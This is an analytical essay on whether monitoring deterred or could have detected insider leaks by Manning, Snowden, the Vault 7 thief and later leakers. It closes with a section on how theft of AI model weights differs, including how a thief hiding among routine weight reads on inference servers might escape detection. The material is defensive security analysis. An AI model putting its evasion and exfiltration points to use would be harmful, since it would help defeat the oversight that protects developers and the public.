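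Binney and Anderson disagree about whether an alarm comes early enough to act on. An alert on the first day of copying could prevent most of a loss, but one that arrives after the insider has left the country only helps start the investigation. The case for limits on access and copying depends on whether they stay in place in daily work, when emergencies arise, people are granted exemptions and colleagues ask for their privileges back.

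## Does the prospect of being identified deter leakers?

Insiders who expect to be identified from the logs may decide not to leak, but only if they mind being identified. Simple arithmetic shows which of them better logging could deter.

### The insider's calculation

Let V stand for the value an insider places on getting the documents out, and q for the chance that somebody stops them first. Trying is then worth (1 − q)V to them. Let p be the chance that somebody identifies them, whether or not the leak succeeds, and C the cost to them if that happens, which might include prison, a lost career or public exposure. The expected cost is pC, so the insider goes ahead if

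(1 − q)V > pC

Someone who counts on staying hidden might value the leak at 10 and rate the harm of being identified at 50. If they think the agency has a one-in-ten chance of stopping them and a one-in-ten chance of identifying them, the expected benefit of trying is 9 and the expected harm is 5, so they leak.

For someone who plans to come forward, p is 1 from the start. If they also put the loss at 50, they must value the leak far more highly, say at 100, to consider it. The table shows how each leaker responds when the agency improves its logs or makes files harder to remove. All the numbers are invented.

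| Situation | Counts on staying hidden (V = 10) | Plans to come forward (V = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with q at 0.1 | 9 against 5: leaks | 90 against 50: leaks |
| Better logs raise p from 0.1 to 0.3 | 9 against 15: doesn't leak | p is already 1, still 90 against 50: leaks |
| Disabled disc drives raise q to 0.6 | 4 against 5: doesn't leak | 40 against 50: doesn't leak |

Deterrence by denial works on both people, whereas the threat of identification deters only the one who hopes to stay hidden. But discouraging someone very committed may take a great deal of denial. Leaking stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 1 − pC/V, which is 0.5 for both people in the table. If the one who plans to come forward valued the leak at 1,000, q would have to exceed 0.95. A barrier that doesn't discourage them from trying may still stop them.

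These are the insider's own estimates and may be wrong, so a log that insiders don't know about doesn't affect their decisions, however complete it is. The two chances are also connected, because a supervisor who sees an alert on the first day of copying can both identify and stop the insider. Even someone who plans to come forward has to stay hidden until the documents are out, so monitoring that leads to action within days might deter them by raising q, but a log that investigators first read a month later would not.

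### What Manning thought the Army could trace

Manning told Adrian Lamo in May 2010 that she didn't expect anyone to trace much. Wired's *'I Can't Believe What I'm Confessing to You'* (2010) prints about a quarter of their chats. In these excerpts, she said that "weak servers, weak logging, weak physical security" and inattentive counter-intelligence had made the copying easy. She also said that the field networks tracked IP addresses poorly, that systems went down and lost their logs, and that hard drives lost their contents when the Army moved or upgraded machines. She had asked an NSA employee whether he could find suspicious activity coming out of local networks, and by her account he shrugged and said it wasn't a priority.

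Manning expected the State Department to be furious about the cables but unable to trace everything. When Lamo asked what she would do if her role seemed about to come out, she said she would try to get her side of the story across. She didn't think her role would come out, because nobody had ever noticed her. O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Adrian Lamo, confidential informant for US Government* reproduces a further exchange in which she said that no one had a clue. She thought 95 per cent of the effort went into the physical security of classified networks and operational security on unclassified ones.

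Manning underestimated her chance of being identified, since Army examiners recovered a good deal from machines she believed the Army had wiped. But she had some basis for her estimate, because the logs had gaps. Deterrence depended on how good she thought the logging was, and she thought it was poor. The Army could easily have told analysts that several agencies were recording their downloads, and that warning might have changed her estimate more than another log she never heard about.

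The chats are imperfect evidence of what she believed when she began. She wrote them after months of copying without trouble, which would have made anyone more confident. They also reached the press through Lamo. However, O'Brien reported from the trial that the Army's lead case agent testified that the chat logs investigators found matched those on Lamo's equipment.

Boing Boing's *Wikileaks* (2010) published a longer extract, obtained from an anonymous source, in which Manning said she wouldn't so much mind life in prison, or even execution, if it weren't for the possibility of her picture appearing all over the world's press. She was in great distress, and it would be unwise to take the comparison literally. But if she meant even part of it, most of C for her was exposure, and a longer sentence would have added little. A high chance of identification might have mattered a great deal to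 her.

Manning acted, up to a point, like someone who hoped to stay hidden. *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) is a transcript of the account she read to the military court in February 2013. She sent her first uploads through Tor, a network that conceals a user's location and identity. In a note with the war reports, she suggested that WikiLeaks might need 90 to 100 days to work out how to release so much data and protect its source.

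But Manning did not act like someone who was carefully keeping the chance of being identified low. She had already rung the Washington Post and left a message on a New York Times answering machine, giving her Skype number and personal email address and saying she had access to important information about Iraq and Afghanistan. After WikiLeaks published the helicopter video, she emailed a captain in her unit a link to the copy on their shared drive so that the captain could compare the two. She didn't switch Tor on when she uploaded the Farah airstrike files. Then she confessed to Lamo, whom she barely knew.

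In court, Manning took "full responsibility" for her decisions, a phrase FAS also quotes. By then she was pleading guilty to some of the charges and had nothing left to hide, so the remark is weak evidence of how she saw the risk in 2010. She also said that she felt relieved after sending the war reports and had a clear conscience, which is more useful evidence because it suggests that she valued the leak highly. Still, she seems closer to the insider who counts on staying hidden. Better logging might have deterred her if she had known about it, but she took enough needless risks that it might not have.

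### What Snowden prepared for

Snowden told the journalists he met in Hong Kong that he did not intend to hide his identity, because he had done nothing wrong. Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013), in *Edward Snowden*, report that he was determined to give up anonymity from the moment he decided to leak. In a note with his first documents, he wrote that he understood he would suffer for his actions. He expected the government to accuse him of breaking the Espionage Act, and said he was willing to sacrifice his career and his home with his girlfriend in Hawaii. He said his only fear was harm to his family, many of whom worked for the government.

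Snowden had several reasons for wanting to be named. In PBS Frontline's *The Frontline Interview*, Barton Gellman, another journalist who received his documents, recalls that Snowden wanted to take responsibility and to show other whistleblowers that they didn't have to hide. If so, coming forward was part of the leak's value to him. Manning had dreaded seeing her picture in the newspapers, but Snowden also hoped that publicity would protect him by making it harder for the government to use underhand methods against him.

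Snowden was much more worried about being stopped. In an online question-and-answer session on 17 June 2013, transcribed by Common Dreams, he said that NSA employees had to declare foreign travel 30 days in advance. He travelled without an advance booking because he thought there was a distinct possibility that the authorities would intercept him on the way. He chose Hong Kong because he expected to be able to work there without being arrested immediately. He would have preferred asylum in Iceland, but he feared that the US government could pressure Iceland before the public had time to react.

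Snowden accepted that the government would identify him, but he left the country so that it could not easily punish him. He said he could not get a fair trial at home and that it would be foolish to volunteer for one if he could do more good outside prison. An agency that relies on identification to deter leakers therefore also depends on being able to reach the people it identifies.

All these explanations come from Snowden, who had reason to present himself as principled and unafraid. He may also have given up less than it seemed by going public on 9 June. He had already failed to return to work, and the NSA's police and other officers had visited his house twice, so the agency would probably have identified him soon anyway. But Gellman says that he and Poitras learned Snowden's name in the second half of May, before any article appeared, which is good evidence that Snowden didn't come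 forward only because the agency was closing in. Techdirt also relayed his claim that he left traces for investigators, which would be a strange thing to do if he had feared the logs.

Snowden has made two statements about punishment that are hard to reconcile. In the June 2013 session he argued that harsh treatment of people such as Manning and Thomas Drake only increases the "scale, scope, and skill" of later disclosures, because people with a conscience will act anyway. He later told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that going home to life in prison would discourage others from doing what he had done. Each statement suited him at the time, since the first was an argument for leniency and the second a justification for staying in Russia.

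Harsher penalties may deter people who value the leak less or have no means of escape. Those who still go ahead will tend to be more committed and better prepared, so harsh penalties could lead to fewer but larger leaks. The Manning and Snowden cases alone can't establish whether that has happened.

Snowden is probably unrepresentative of leakers. Gellman said he knew of no other important source in his lifetime who had voluntarily come forward. By Gellman's account, even Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, acknowledged it only after he was caught. If most leakers hope to stay anonymous, better logging could deter more of them than Snowden's example suggests.

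### Monitoring at work

Leaks on this scale are too rare for experiments, but researchers have studied how monitoring affects more common kinds of misconduct. The closest parallel is probably hospital employees, also insiders, who look at patients' records without a work reason.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 medical staff at a large academic medical centre. The centre's monitoring system had flagged each of them between January and July 2018 for opening the record of a patient they weren't treating. The researchers randomly selected 219 to receive an email the same night, which said that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

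By the end of July, 4 of the employees who got the email (2 per cent) had opened a record without authorisation again, compared with 90 of those who didn't get it (40 per cent). Those 90 accounted for 326 further incidents. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the difference can't be due to offenders losing their jobs or their access.

The hospital's software recorded and flagged employees in both groups equally reliably, yet two-fifths of those who received no email offended again. The email reduced repeat offenses by telling people that the hospital had noticed them. This also depended on the hospital acting on its logs within hours.

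Another team should repeat the trial before anybody relies on its exact figures. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also says that the researchers chose the recipients at random, and it doesn't explain the contradiction. Its methods section describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to be left over from a different study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of access. None of this is likely to explain the difference between 2 and 40 per cent.

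A bigger difficulty is that these employees probably had little to gain. Of the 326 repeat incidents, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first offence, which looks more like curiosity about a relative or colleague than bulk copying. When V is that small, a modest rise in pC is enough to outweigh it. Some of the staff may not have realised they were breaking a rule, in which case the email worked mainly by informing them, not by scaring them. Manning and Snowden knew the rules and thought they had a strong reason to break them.

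The trial also measured only second offences, since everyone in it had already committed one. A warning that night would come too late to stop a leaker who takes a single document. Manning and Snowden copied for months, so it would have reached them before they had taken most of the documents. The fellow administrator's question in 2012 didn't stop Snowden, but a colleague is easier to ignore than a message from the security office.

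Restaurant workers who steal gain money. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) analysed theft and sales at 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that installed software to detect staff theft. The firms installed it at different times, which made it possible to use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose weekly theft falls from $100 to $70 at restaurants that have just installed the software, and from $100 to $90 over the same weeks at restaurants that haven't. The method attributes only the extra $20 fall to the software, because something else must have caused the $10 fall that both groups shared.

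They found that theft fell significantly and productivity rose, seemingly mainly because employees changed their behaviour and much less because firms replaced them. This matters because monitoring can also reduce theft by helping managers catch and dismiss thieves, which isn't deterrence. A Washington University in St. Louis release, *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, reports that revenue rose by about 7 per cent. Staff who steal less may also put more effort into selling, so that figure doesn't measure how much theft fell.

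Staff who steal from a restaurant need to stay hidden and usually want to keep their jobs. They are more like an insider who sells secrets over several years than one who plans to give everything to a newspaper and leave the country. They also steal small sums repeatedly, and no single theft is worth much risk. A foreign government could offer an insider enough money to make V far larger than anything in a restaurant till. The study supports the idea that monitoring changes ordinary employees' behaviour, but it can't show that the effect would hold when the stakes are that high.

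Surveys that ask employees what they would do are less informative. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey of staff at a medical centre in Taiwan. The more closely employees thought the hospital monitored their computers, the less the certainty of punishment affected whether they intended to follow the privacy policy. Perhaps staff who already feel watched assume they will be punished, so being told that punishment is certain adds nothing. The survey used a convenience sample from one hospital, and people's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do when they think nobody is watching.

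Criminologists, notably Daniel Nagin, have argued that the certainty of being caught deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment. The hospital trial fits this view, because the email made detection seem certain and mentioned no penalty. In the insider's calculation, by contrast, doubling C has the same effect as doubling p. If real people respond more to p, an agency would do better to tell employees promptly when it has noticed something than to threaten them with longer sentences. Prompt notice would still not deter a person who plans to come forward.

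### People who changed their minds

Manning and Snowden are famous because they were not deterred from leaking. Someone who considered leaking but decided against it because of the monitoring leaves no case to study, so a history of known leaks makes deterrence look weaker than it is.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 insiders would leak without monitoring, of whom 95 count on staying hidden and 5 plan to come forward. Monitoring deters 80 of the 95, which leaves 20 leakers. A researcher who interviewed those 20 would find nobody whom monitoring had deterred, even though it had prevented four-fifths of the leaks. A quarter of the 20 would have planned to come forward, compared with a twentieth without monitoring. Leakers as a group would seem to have become less afraid of identification, because monitoring had deterred most of those who counted on staying hidden.

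An agency can make the opposite mistake and credit its software for a decade without leaks when nobody was tempted to leak. To rule out luck, it would need a comparison like the one in the restaurants, between sites that had the software and similar sites that didn't. The intelligence agencies did install monitoring at different times in different places, but large leaks are too rare for such a comparison to reveal much. If 50 sites would have one leak a year in total without monitoring, and monitoring halved that rate, the expected number of leaks over ten years would fall from ten to five. Even if monitoring had no effect, there would be five or fewer leaks about one time in fifteen, so a decade of data would still leave some doubt.

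Smaller breaches are more frequent and could be counted. An agency could copy the hospital trial by taking the employees whom its software flags for opening documents outside their work and notifying a random half of them the same day. It could then compare how often each group did it again. This would measure deterrence among the curious and the careless better than among determined leakers. The notices might also frighten people who were preparing a lawful complaint. A spy who received one would know to destroy the evidence or leave, so investigators would probably prefer to watch that person quietly.

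## Would monitoring have raised an alarm in time?

The hospital's emails worked because its software picked out employees within hours. An alarm meant to stop a leak has to leave time for more than an email. Somebody must establish that the activity isn't ordinary work, and a manager must suspend the account before the material is out. Manning and Snowden both did things that a simple rule could have flagged, in some cases months before anyone knew of a leak:

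| Leaker | Signal | Date | Time left | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Searches for "WikiLeaks" on Intelink | From 1 December 2009 | One to two months before she uploaded the war reports | Intelink's security staff, then her unit |
| Manning | WikiLeaks published a cable from the Reykjavik embassy | 18 February 2010 | 38 days before the heavy copying of cables | State Department, then the Army |
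| Manning | wget fetched detainee assessments | 7 March 2010 | 21 days before the heavy copying of cables | Her unit |
| Manning | Tens of thousands of connections a day to the cable server | From 28 March 2010 | 12 days before the busiest period ended | State Department, then the Army |
| Snowden | A new entry in his security record | Spring 2009 | Three years before the mass downloads | NSA security office |
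| Snowden | Mass downloads with wget | From 12 July 2012 | Weeks before he removed documents; 311 days before he left | His managers and NSA security |
| Snowden | Searches of colleagues' personal drives | Undated, after the first downloads | Unknown | His managers and NSA security |
| Snowden | After-hours visits to his old desk | Spring 2013 | At most eight weeks before he left | Building security and network staff |

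### What an alarm could have saved in Iraq

An alert on searches for "WikiLeaks" would have come earliest, but it would also have flagged anyone following up the Army's own report on the organisation, so a reviewer would have needed another reason for suspicion. There was little else to find in December 2009, because downloading incident reports in bulk was Manning's job. Her work explained every step in the theft of the war reports except taking a disc home, and discs lay all over the office.

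The State Department got a different kind of warning in February 2010. WikiLeaks published the Reykjavik cable, so the department knew that somebody with access to its cables was leaking. Checking the cable server's log right away might have revealed the gap in it five weeks before the heavy copying began.

A rule against unapproved programs could have raised an alarm about wget on 7 March. Manning might have said she needed it for data mining, but she would have struggled to explain why an Iraq war analyst was using it to collect files on Guantánamo detainees. If her unit had acted that week, it would probably have stopped her from taking most of the State Department's cables. But by then she had uploaded some 491,000 war reports, about two-thirds of the documents she leaked.

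The traffic to the cable server was conspicuous from 28 March, but the department's staff would have had to notice it, trace the address to an Army network, reach someone in Iraq and find out which of two analysts had been using the workstation. Twelve days is long enough to do that if the agencies involved have a routine for it, but these agencies apparently had none.

### Snowden's ten months

Snowden's security record contained a warning before the mass downloads began. When he moved to NSA contract work in 2009, NSA security staff checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database and found nothing against him. According to the House Intelligence Committee, an entry was added about three weeks later, and the NSA didn't learn of it at the time. The government has redacted the entry's contents, but it was serious enough that the CIA refused him access to CIA information the following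 year, and his employer put him on leave for three months until it found him work that needed no clearance.

A contractor reinvestigated Snowden in 2011 and again found nothing. A later government review called that work incomplete because the investigators had never spoken to his CIA supervisors or tried to verify that he had worked there. If every employer had to be told about changes to a cleared person's record, the NSA would have had three years to ask questions. Officials have since fixed the database's alerts for entries of this kind. The committee is unsure whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had known. An old personnel problem is weak evidence that somebody will leak, but it might have been a reason not to make him an administrator.

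Snowden flew to Hong Kong 311 days after his first mass downloads, but he began removing documents the same summer the downloads started. To keep every document in the building, the agency would have had to act on an alarm within weeks.

An alarm in the autumn of 2012 could still have limited the harm. No journalist appears to have received any documents from Snowden until the spring of 2013, so if agents had searched his house before then, they might have recovered the copies. They would have had much less time to recover Manning's, because she sent them to WikiLeaks within weeks of making them.

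Snowden's searches of colleagues' personal drives would have been a better signal than the volume of data he moved. No administrator's job requires reading the files of people who are deciding whether to hire him. If administrators had to enter a support request number before opening someone else's drive, software could flag any drive they opened without a matching request assigned to them. This check wouldn't require deciding how large a transfer has to be to count as suspicious.

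### Testing the committee's three controls

The House Intelligence Committee proposed three controls: detecting the misuse of download tools, disabling unneeded removable media, and requiring two people to transfer data. It thought these would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced how much he took. Elsewhere in its review, the committee is firmer and lists the two-person rule among the steps that "would have stopped Snowden". Each control has to be tested against the innocent explanations he could have given because of his job.

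It is easy to detect wget but harder to tell when someone is misusing it. An alert every time the program ran would have flagged Snowden along with every administrator who used it properly. A better rule would have been based on what the tool was fetching, since a script that collects every numbered page on another agency's website doesn't look much like one that moves files between Hawaii's own servers. Even then, Snowden would probably have had an explanation ready.

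Disabling removable media would have been more of an obstacle, depending on who was exempt. The committee's wording covers only staff with no work reason to use it. Its footnotes cite an NSA paper on the purpose of a working disc drive and USB drive, which suggests that the agency could give a reason for them. If the NSA had accepted that reason in 2012, Snowden would have kept his drives. The control would have worked better in spring 2013, when he had become an analyst and no longer needed to move data for his job, but his old workstation still let him take files out. The NSA would have had to withdraw his permission to use removable media on every machine he could reach when he changed jobs.

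The case for two-person transfer is the strongest. Snowden's job gave him a reason to move files between servers, but not to copy them onto a disc or drive. A second person would therefore have been asking about the step he could least justify.

Snowden would also have had to get past that person repeatedly. Suppose he needed 20 transfers and a rather careless colleague approved nine out of ten improper requests. The chance that all 20 went through would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that each decision is independent, and a colleague who trusted Snowden once would probably trust him again. His success in getting other people's credentials suggests that many colleagues did trust him.

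The committee's claim is therefore plausible, mostly because of two-person transfer. That control would more likely have limited how much Snowden took than prevented him from leaking at all. An insider who can't write to a disc can still carry out a few printed pages or notes. Twenty pages about phone records would have caused a scandal in June 2013, though the Defense Department wouldn't have had 1.5 million documents to review.

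### Ten leakers among a million users

An agency looking for an unknown leaker has to apply its rules to everyone, and even an accurate rule then produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a million people use the government's classified networks and ten of them are leakers. A detector flags 90 per cent of leakers and only 1 per cent of everyone else:

| | Leakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 999,990 |
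| Flagged | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 990,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is a leaker is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

About one alarm in 1,100 would be real. The detector is decent, but there are 100,000 innocent users for every leaker, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 110,000.

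If the 10,000 false alarms arrive over a year and each takes two hours to check, they amount to 20,000 hours of work, or about eleven full-time analysts. A government with a million users could afford that, but not if the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of users every day. Keeping the analysts attentive is harder. Each would clear about 900 alarms a year and meet a real leaker roughly once every fifteen months. By then they would have heard hundreds of mundane, truthful explanations, and the leaker's would sound just as mundane.

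An agency can improve the odds by checking flagged users against other evidence. If a second test also catches 90 per cent of leakers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people, about eight leakers and 100 others will fail both. About one suspect in 13 is then a leaker, which easily justifies an investigation. But this calculation assumes that innocent people who fail one test are no more likely than anyone else to fail the other. That is untrue for administrators, because the same job explains the download tool, the heavy traffic and the full network drive. Three alerts about Snowden would therefore have provided little more information than one.

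False alarms also tempt an agency to exempt the people who cause them most often. Suppose 10,000 of the million users are administrators, and half of them trip the rule while doing their jobs. They would account for 5,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, so exempting them would halve the analysts' workload. It would also stop the agency from watching the people best placed to copy everything. The NSA could have had much the same gap without a written exemption if its system treated administrators' heavy traffic as normal.

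Limits on access make alarms more useful. If only 5,000 people could write to removable media, and five of the ten leakers were among them, the same detector applied to that group would produce four or five true alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 12 would be real. The other five leakers would escape this detector, but they would need a slower way to take the data out.

### Vault 7

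The leaks after Snowden show how this works in practice, since the government had by then ordered agencies to monitor their users. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools, a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016 and that the agency didn't learn of the theft until the announcement.

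The tools were on a software development network called DevLAN. The CIA had been an early leader in securing its main office network, but it let the teams that ran specialised systems largely police themselves. DevLAN had no user activity monitoring and no robust auditing of its servers. Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available to everyone indefinitely. The task force blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security.

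The network met every CIA requirement at the time of the theft, although the White House's 2012 minimum standards called for monitoring on all classified networks. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Congress had also told the Director of National Intelligence to have the standards fully in place on top-secret networks at the CIA and six other agencies by 1 October 2014. The task force admits that the CIA was slow to extend monitoring beyond its main network because of how it allocated resources and cultural resistance within the agency.

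With so few records, the CIA could only estimate that it lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range in which the upper figure is almost 190 times the lower. The disputed estimates of how many documents Snowden removed are much closer together, at 1 million and 1.5 million.

The task force judged that monitoring and better auditing "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft". "Possibly" seems right, because somebody with administrator access can copy a great deal in an evening, and an alert might not have reached an analyst until the next morning, after the drive had left the building. If the alert was for a shared account, the analyst would then have had to work out who had used it. But even with a late alert, the CIA would have learned of the theft in 2016 and had most of a year to warn its officers and replace the tools before WikiLeaks described them publicly.

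The CIA also had warning signs about a particular person. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft, which prosecutors dated to 20 April 2016. They said that managers had already caught him restoring his own administrator privileges after they had revoked them, and had formally warned him. The CIA report, which doesn't name him, says the agency failed to act "in a coordinated fashion" on warning signs about a person or persons with access. Medical staff, personnel officers, security and line managers each knew of only some of the signs. An alert when an administrator restores their own access would produce very few false alarms. In this case managers noticed without an alert, and their formal warning didn't prevent the theft.

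### Leaks of a few documents

Reality Winner leaked far less than Manning or Snowden. On 9 May 2017, Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed one report about Russian interference in the 2016 election, which she then mailed to the news site The Intercept. A reporter contacted the government about it on 30 May. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and of those, only Winner had been in email contact with the news site from her work computer. Agents arrested her on 3 June, two days before the article appeared.

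The investigation went very well, but no alarm based on volume would have caught her on 9 May, because she printed only one document. To stop her, the NSA would have had to question an employee over a single printout, and its staff presumably print thousands of reports for ordinary reasons. Investigators could make use of the records only once they knew from the reporter's enquiry which report to look for.

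Jack Teixeira's superiors had much more opportunity to stop him. He was an Air National Guardsman who maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit in Massachusetts, and he shared classified information in chat groups on Discord for more than a year. In September 2022 colleagues saw him taking notes on classified material, and his superiors told him to stop. In October they told him to stop looking into intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. He kept his access throughout, even after another colleague saw him looking at unrelated intelligence in early 2023.

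The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, found that members of the unit had deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The Inspector General thought the leaking would probably have ended several months earlier if they had told officials everything. The report also fairly criticised the unit for not monitoring what people printed. But the unit had failed to act properly on several warnings from its own staff, and it might have treated an alert from print monitoring the same way.

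Teixeira's leak was discovered in April 2023, when the documents spread from a closed Discord group to other social media. Records of what he had opened and searched for then helped to confirm his identity. According to the FBI's affidavit, he had opened one document about a day before its contents appeared online, and he searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on 6 April, as the story broke. Discord's billing records were at least as important, because they connected the account to his name and address. The Air Force later punished some of his superiors, as reported in The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*.

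Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked two top-secret documents about an American ally's plans for a military strike. He opened and printed both on 17 October 2024, according to the official release summarised in Fox News' *81 people arrested amid Los Angeles riots*. The Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* suggests that he shared them the same day. They were soon on social media. A review that took even a day would have been too late to stop him.

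Harici's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to three years for leaking Israel’s military plans* reports that FBI investigators traced the download to the US embassy in Phnom Penh, where Rahman worked. They arrested him in Cambodia the following month, according to AFP's *37 months in prison for ex-CIA analyst who leaked docs* (2025). Investigators identified him quickly, but he had been leaking "for months" by then, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*. Harici says he admitted leaking more than a dozen documents in all. The logs used to identify him in November had presumably recorded the earlier leaks, but nobody knew which entries mattered until two documents became public.

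### Caught at work

Nathan Laatsch was a data scientist and IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency who worked with its Insider Threat Division. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government offering classified information, and an FBI agent posing as its representative replied. Law&Crime reports that he claimed "intimate knowledge of how DIA tracks and monitors user activity". The claim was credible because he had helped with the agency's insider threat tools.

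The FBI's investigation of Laatsch began with a tip, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, not with monitoring software. Once agents were involved, cameras at his office recorded him copying information into a notepad over three days and hiding the pages in his clothing, and a colleague also saw him hiding pages, according to Good Morning America. He was arrested on 29 May 2025 and pleaded guilty in August 2026, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*.

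The best argument for monitoring may be that evading it is slow. Laatsch boasted of knowing how monitoring worked, but an insider who writes things out by hand to avoid the computer's records gives up nearly all of a computer's speed. Nobody could have copied 250,000 cables at that rate. A few handwritten pages may be enough, though, for a foreign government that wants one particular secret.

The case of Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones is the most recent, and the best evidence that an alarm can work against an administrator. He held a top-secret clearance and worked for a government contractor in Maryland. Prosecutors allege that between October 2025 and January 2026 he repeatedly opened classified reports he had no work reason to see, and passed information to a reporter. He faces five counts of unlawfully transmitting defence information and one of retaining it, according to Southern Maryland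 News Net's *PG County Man Charged for Unlawful Transmission & Retention*. A court may reject these allegations.

Perez-Lugones had apparently tried to disguise what he was printing, but ClearanceJobs reports that his employer detected the activity, which led to the FBI's involvement. ClearanceJobs takes this as a sign of an active insider risk programme. Workplace printers commonly log who printed a file and the file's name (The Intercept, 2026).

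The alarm came too late to prevent the first leaks. According to the indictment, as described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the defendant copied from an intelligence report three days before the Washington Post published an article containing some of the same information on 31 October. Three more of the five articles in the charges had appeared by 8 January 2026, when agents searched his home and car, and the fifth came out the next day. Agents found several documents marked secret in the search, so the alarm may well have prevented further leaks. It is less clear how much the software contributed, because the first article gave officials a leak to investigate, and that may have prompted somebody to look.

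### The record since 2016

The six cases differ a good deal in how long the leak went unnoticed:

| Case | Records | What first exposed it | First known act to discovery | What the logs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault 7 (2016) | No user monitoring, weak server auditing | WikiLeaks' announcement | About a year | Raised no alarm and couldn't show what was missing |
| Winner (2017) | Print and email records | A reporter's enquiry | 21 days | Identified her |
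| Teixeira (2022–23) | Records of documents opened; no monitoring of printing | Posts spreading on social media | More than a year | Helped confirm his identity |
| Rahman (2024) | Records of downloads | Posts on social media | Months; about a day for the last two documents | Identified him |
| Laatsch (2025) | Office cameras | A tip | Within the month | Recorded the copying after the FBI knew |
| Perez-Lugones (2025–26, alleged) | Print records | Detection by his employer | At most 72 days | Apparently led to him, after several articles |

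Monitoring seems to have exposed the leak in only one of these cases, and only after publication had begun. The FBI stopped Laatsch before he reached a foreign government, but it was acting on a tip. Investigators clearly succeeded in identifying Winner and Rahman, but their cases show how little time small leaks allow, since someone can print one or two documents and take them out the same day. Copying on the scale of Manning's or Snowden's takes longer, so monitoring has a better chance of raising an alarm in time.

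However, six prosecutions are a poor sample for judging monitoring, because they leave out people who were caught early and thefts that were never detected. If software catches an employee on the first day, the agency may withdraw their clearance and dismiss them without the public ever hearing of it. The CIA task force noted that if the thief had given the Vault 7 tools to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known they were gone.

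## How stealing model weights differs from leaking documents

The leaks by Manning and Snowden and the theft of the Vault 7 tools all came to light because someone talked to the authorities or published the material. A thief who steals model weights for a government or a rival company has no reason to tell anyone, since they can run the model privately for years. The developer would still have its own copy and might not notice the theft.

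Because of this silence, investigators would not have the kind of clue that led to Reality Winner, which was a reporter's enquiry about a particular report. An AI company may never learn that its weights were stolen unless its own records show that a copy left.

Known leaks are a poor guide to how often model weights are stolen. A 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In both, copies appeared online. Any such count would miss thefts that stayed secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never became public.

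An employee who sells weights and wants to keep the job has to stay hidden, which Snowden did not, so a higher chance of being identified should be a stronger deterrent. For this reason, RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights. The warning won't deter a hacker in another country, and it may do little to deter an employee whom a foreign agency has deceived. A recruiter can pose as anybody, and might persuade someone who wants AI to develop more slowly that the theft will help slow it down.

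### One complete copy

A stolen document is worth something by itself. A leaker with one percent of the State Department's cables would still have had 2,500 of them, and an alarm in March 2010 would still have left WikiLeaks with 491,000 war reports. But one percent of a model's weights is probably useless, although RAND cautions that researchers may yet find a use for it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. An alarm that stops the copying of weights halfway could therefore deny the thief most of their value.

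Stopping a theft halfway may be too late for some models. Many large models contain sections called experts and use only a few of them to process each word. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

To use a full copy of the weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that a competitor could then adapt the model or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. The CIA could replace its tools once it knew about Vault 7, but an AI company cannot recall a stolen model or change what it can do. A company that discovered the theft could warn the government and its customers, but the stolen model would keep working and would lose value only as newer models appeared.

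Working out what was taken is simpler for an AI company than it was for the NSA. The company only has to establish whether a full copy of the weights left, which version it was, and when. It could do that with much less complete records, provided they cover every place where a copy exists. Researchers may copy weights to another server for convenience, so RAND advises companies to prevent untracked copies or regularly search their networks for them.

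### Reading and leaving

Manning's downloads were conspicuous because no analyst reads 250,000 cables, whereas a server that answers users' questions typically loads all of a model's weights into memory whenever it starts. A large company runs many such servers. *CloakLM* says they may sit in rented or shared data centres in many places, using the same unchanged weights for millions of requests. An access log therefore records many routine reads of the full weights, and a thief who had taken over one of the servers would be hard to find in it.

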